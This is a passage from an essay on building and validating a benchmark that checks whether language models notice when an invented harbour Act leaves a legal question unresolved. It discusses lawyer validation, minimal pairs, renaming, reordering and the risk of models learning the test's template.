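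The writer sets the rules for keeping an item before seeing the replies. For example, a definite answer might stay in the key if at least five of the six lawyers give it. If the lawyers reject the intended status but agree on another, the writer relabels the item. If they don't agree on any status, the writer drops it. The canoe in the alcove is a likely candidate for relabelling, because many lawyers hold that a purpose clause cannot override clear words. If five of them say that Ana needs a permit, the answer becomes yes, unless the writer adds an instruction about method.

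The report on the test should give the lawyers' agreement for each kind of change before any items were removed, and the number of items removed or relabelled. Agreement on the remaining items alone would look high because the writer had discarded those the lawyers disagreed on.

Using language models as validators is cheaper. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) uses models both to insert contradictions into existing contracts and to validate the results. This can produce thousands of items, but models with the same blind spots could approve a conflict that a lawyer would explain away in a sentence.

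### Removing the keyword cues

A model could do well on the changed Acts without understanding them. It might learn that the phrase "and other gear" usually goes with "not determined", or learn to hedge when an Act has a purpose clause. Minimal pairs guard against this by keeping the phrase and changing the right answer. For instance, "and other gear" appears in both the question about the anchor, which has no definite answer, and the one about the fishing rod, which does.

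The writer should give credit for a pair only when the model gets both halves right. A model that answers every changed Act as if nothing had changed would get half of the planter items right (those with section 1) but none of the pairs.

The two versions must differ only in the intended way. For a test about overstated scientific claims, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires each edit to change one thing, add no facts, keep the same style, and keep the sentence's length within a fixed percentage of the original. In the harbour Act, a rule about the colour of the harbour office's door could replace a deleted section.

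Swapping a provision can also reveal whether a model used it. *TenetBench* (2026) does this with Russian codes of professional ethics. A judging model first finds that an answer violates a clause, then receives a different clause in its place. The model changed its verdict to "not violated" about 91% of the time when the new clause came from another profession's code, but only about 69% of the time when it came from the same code. Some of those unchanged verdicts may be right, because another clause in the same code can cover the same conduct.

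Renaming tests whether a model depends on particular words. If "vessel" becomes "craft", "quay" becomes "wharf" and "crowns" becomes "marks", the answers under the clear Act should stay the same. Han and colleagues found that models did better with an explicit revision than with one that rephrased the law to the same effect, which suggests that they partly match keywords. Once the writer deletes section 1, though, "craft" and "vessel" may cover slightly different things, so the lawyers would have to check the renamed planter question separately. Servantez and colleagues had a model suggest alternative wordings for their bankruptcy cases. Because models sometimes change a material fact when rephrasing, a legal professional screened the suggestions and turned them into fixed templates.

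Reordering the provisions tests whether interpretation depends on their position. Moving the fee to the start of the Act should change nothing. The writer can also swap the two sections about where boats must stand, and likewise the two about lights.

### Does the writer's opinion become the key?

For conflicts and silence, a program can check the label by going through every section and confirming that none sets a fee, or that two sections apply and nothing ranks them. In those cases, the writer can point to this check if a critic says the design only tests whether a model agrees with the writer about what the law leaves open. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes a similar point about arithmetic problems like those in TreeCut, whose known structure makes it possible to decide whether they are solvable. Published linguistics puzzles have no such structure, so researchers can only estimate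 which clues an answer depends on. The planter is more like the linguistics puzzles, so its label needs the lawyers.

This reply still leaves some room for judgment. A lawyer who reads "the fee" in section 3 as "a reasonable fee" would say that the Act does set a fee, though vaguely, and the program would never produce that reading. Six lawyers trained in the same country may also share a habit that lawyers elsewhere would reject.

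Validation also narrows the test, because removing every item whose status the lawyers dispute leaves only clear-cut examples of unclear law. Some of the hardest questions in practice are about whether a text is clear at all. Afane and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own cases, which they made incomplete by withholding facts. Real files also contain conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed. A model could therefore do well on the harbour Act and still miss much of the uncertainty in a real file.

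### An Act with no courts behind it

In a real town, a dispute about Ravi's planter would eventually end, perhaps because a court ruled on it, the harbour office issued guidance or the council amended the Act. *CALRK-Bench* includes questions about why the outcome on one legal issue changed over time, with causes that include amendments, new precedents and changes in social conditions. An invented Act has no such history, so it may make law seem less settled than it is.

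The writer can also add some of that history. Suppose the prompt for the version without section 1 includes this ruling: "In 2021 the Harbour Court held that a dinghy used as a sandpit was a vessel, because its builder had made it to carry people." If the prompt makes that court's rulings binding, Ravi needs a permit. If the ruling came from another town's court and isn't binding here, the question stays open, though Ravi's case is weaker. The writer could instead add a harbour office regulation that defines "vessel". He et al. draw the same comparison for rules that govern AI systems, likening their limits on interpretation to the canons that constrain judges, and their rewriting of unclear rules to the work of agencies.

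But one ruling about a sandpit is much easier to use than 40 rulings that each resemble the planter in some respects. The test would not show whether a model can find the relevant rulings, weigh them against one another, or notice that a later court has stopped following one without saying so. A model that correctly calls the planter question open under the invented Act might also call it open in a real town where a court settled it years ago.

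### Learning the template

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) describes a set of mathematics problems made unanswerable in five ways, such as deleting a key condition or making it ambiguous, and uses the set both to test models and to train them to recognize what they cannot know. If a developer also trained a model on the harbour Acts, the model might learn that a short Act with an extra section 6 usually leaves a question unresolved.

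Keeping the items private and writing Acts about libraries, allotments and dog kennels would help, but new subjects are not enough. The puzzles that Kazemi and colleagues generated for BoardgameQA used different characters and actions in training and testing, but the generator had only six kinds of rule. A better precaution is to leave some kinds of change out of any published examples. The private items might include a reference to a section that doesn't exist, or an "or" that could mean "one or the other" or "one or both". A model that had learned only the published changes should do noticeably worse on these.

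Writers can hold back only the kinds of change they have thought of. Some learning of templates is also legitimate, since lawyers learn to check for definitions, exceptions and conflicts in a fixed order, and a checklist helped Sonnet with the benefit claims. To find out whether a model has learned more than the test's own patterns, a researcher could use a recent real statute that a legislature had to amend because it left a question open. The model would receive the original text, without any of the labels used here, and a question that the text did not answer. Both versions would have to date from after the model's training, so that it could not remember the amendment.
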